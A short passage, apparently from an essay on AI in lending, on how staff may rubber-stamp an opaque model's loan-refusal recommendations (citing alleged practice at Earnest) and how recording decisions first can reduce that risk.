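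For example, a lender could use an opaque model to find payslips with inconsistent figures. An employee would check those figures herself, decide on the loan and give her own reasons. If the model instead recommended refusing the loan, she might follow the recommendation and then look for a reason in the file, as Earnest's employees allegedly did. The lender could reduce this risk by having her record her decision and reasons before she sees the recommendation.
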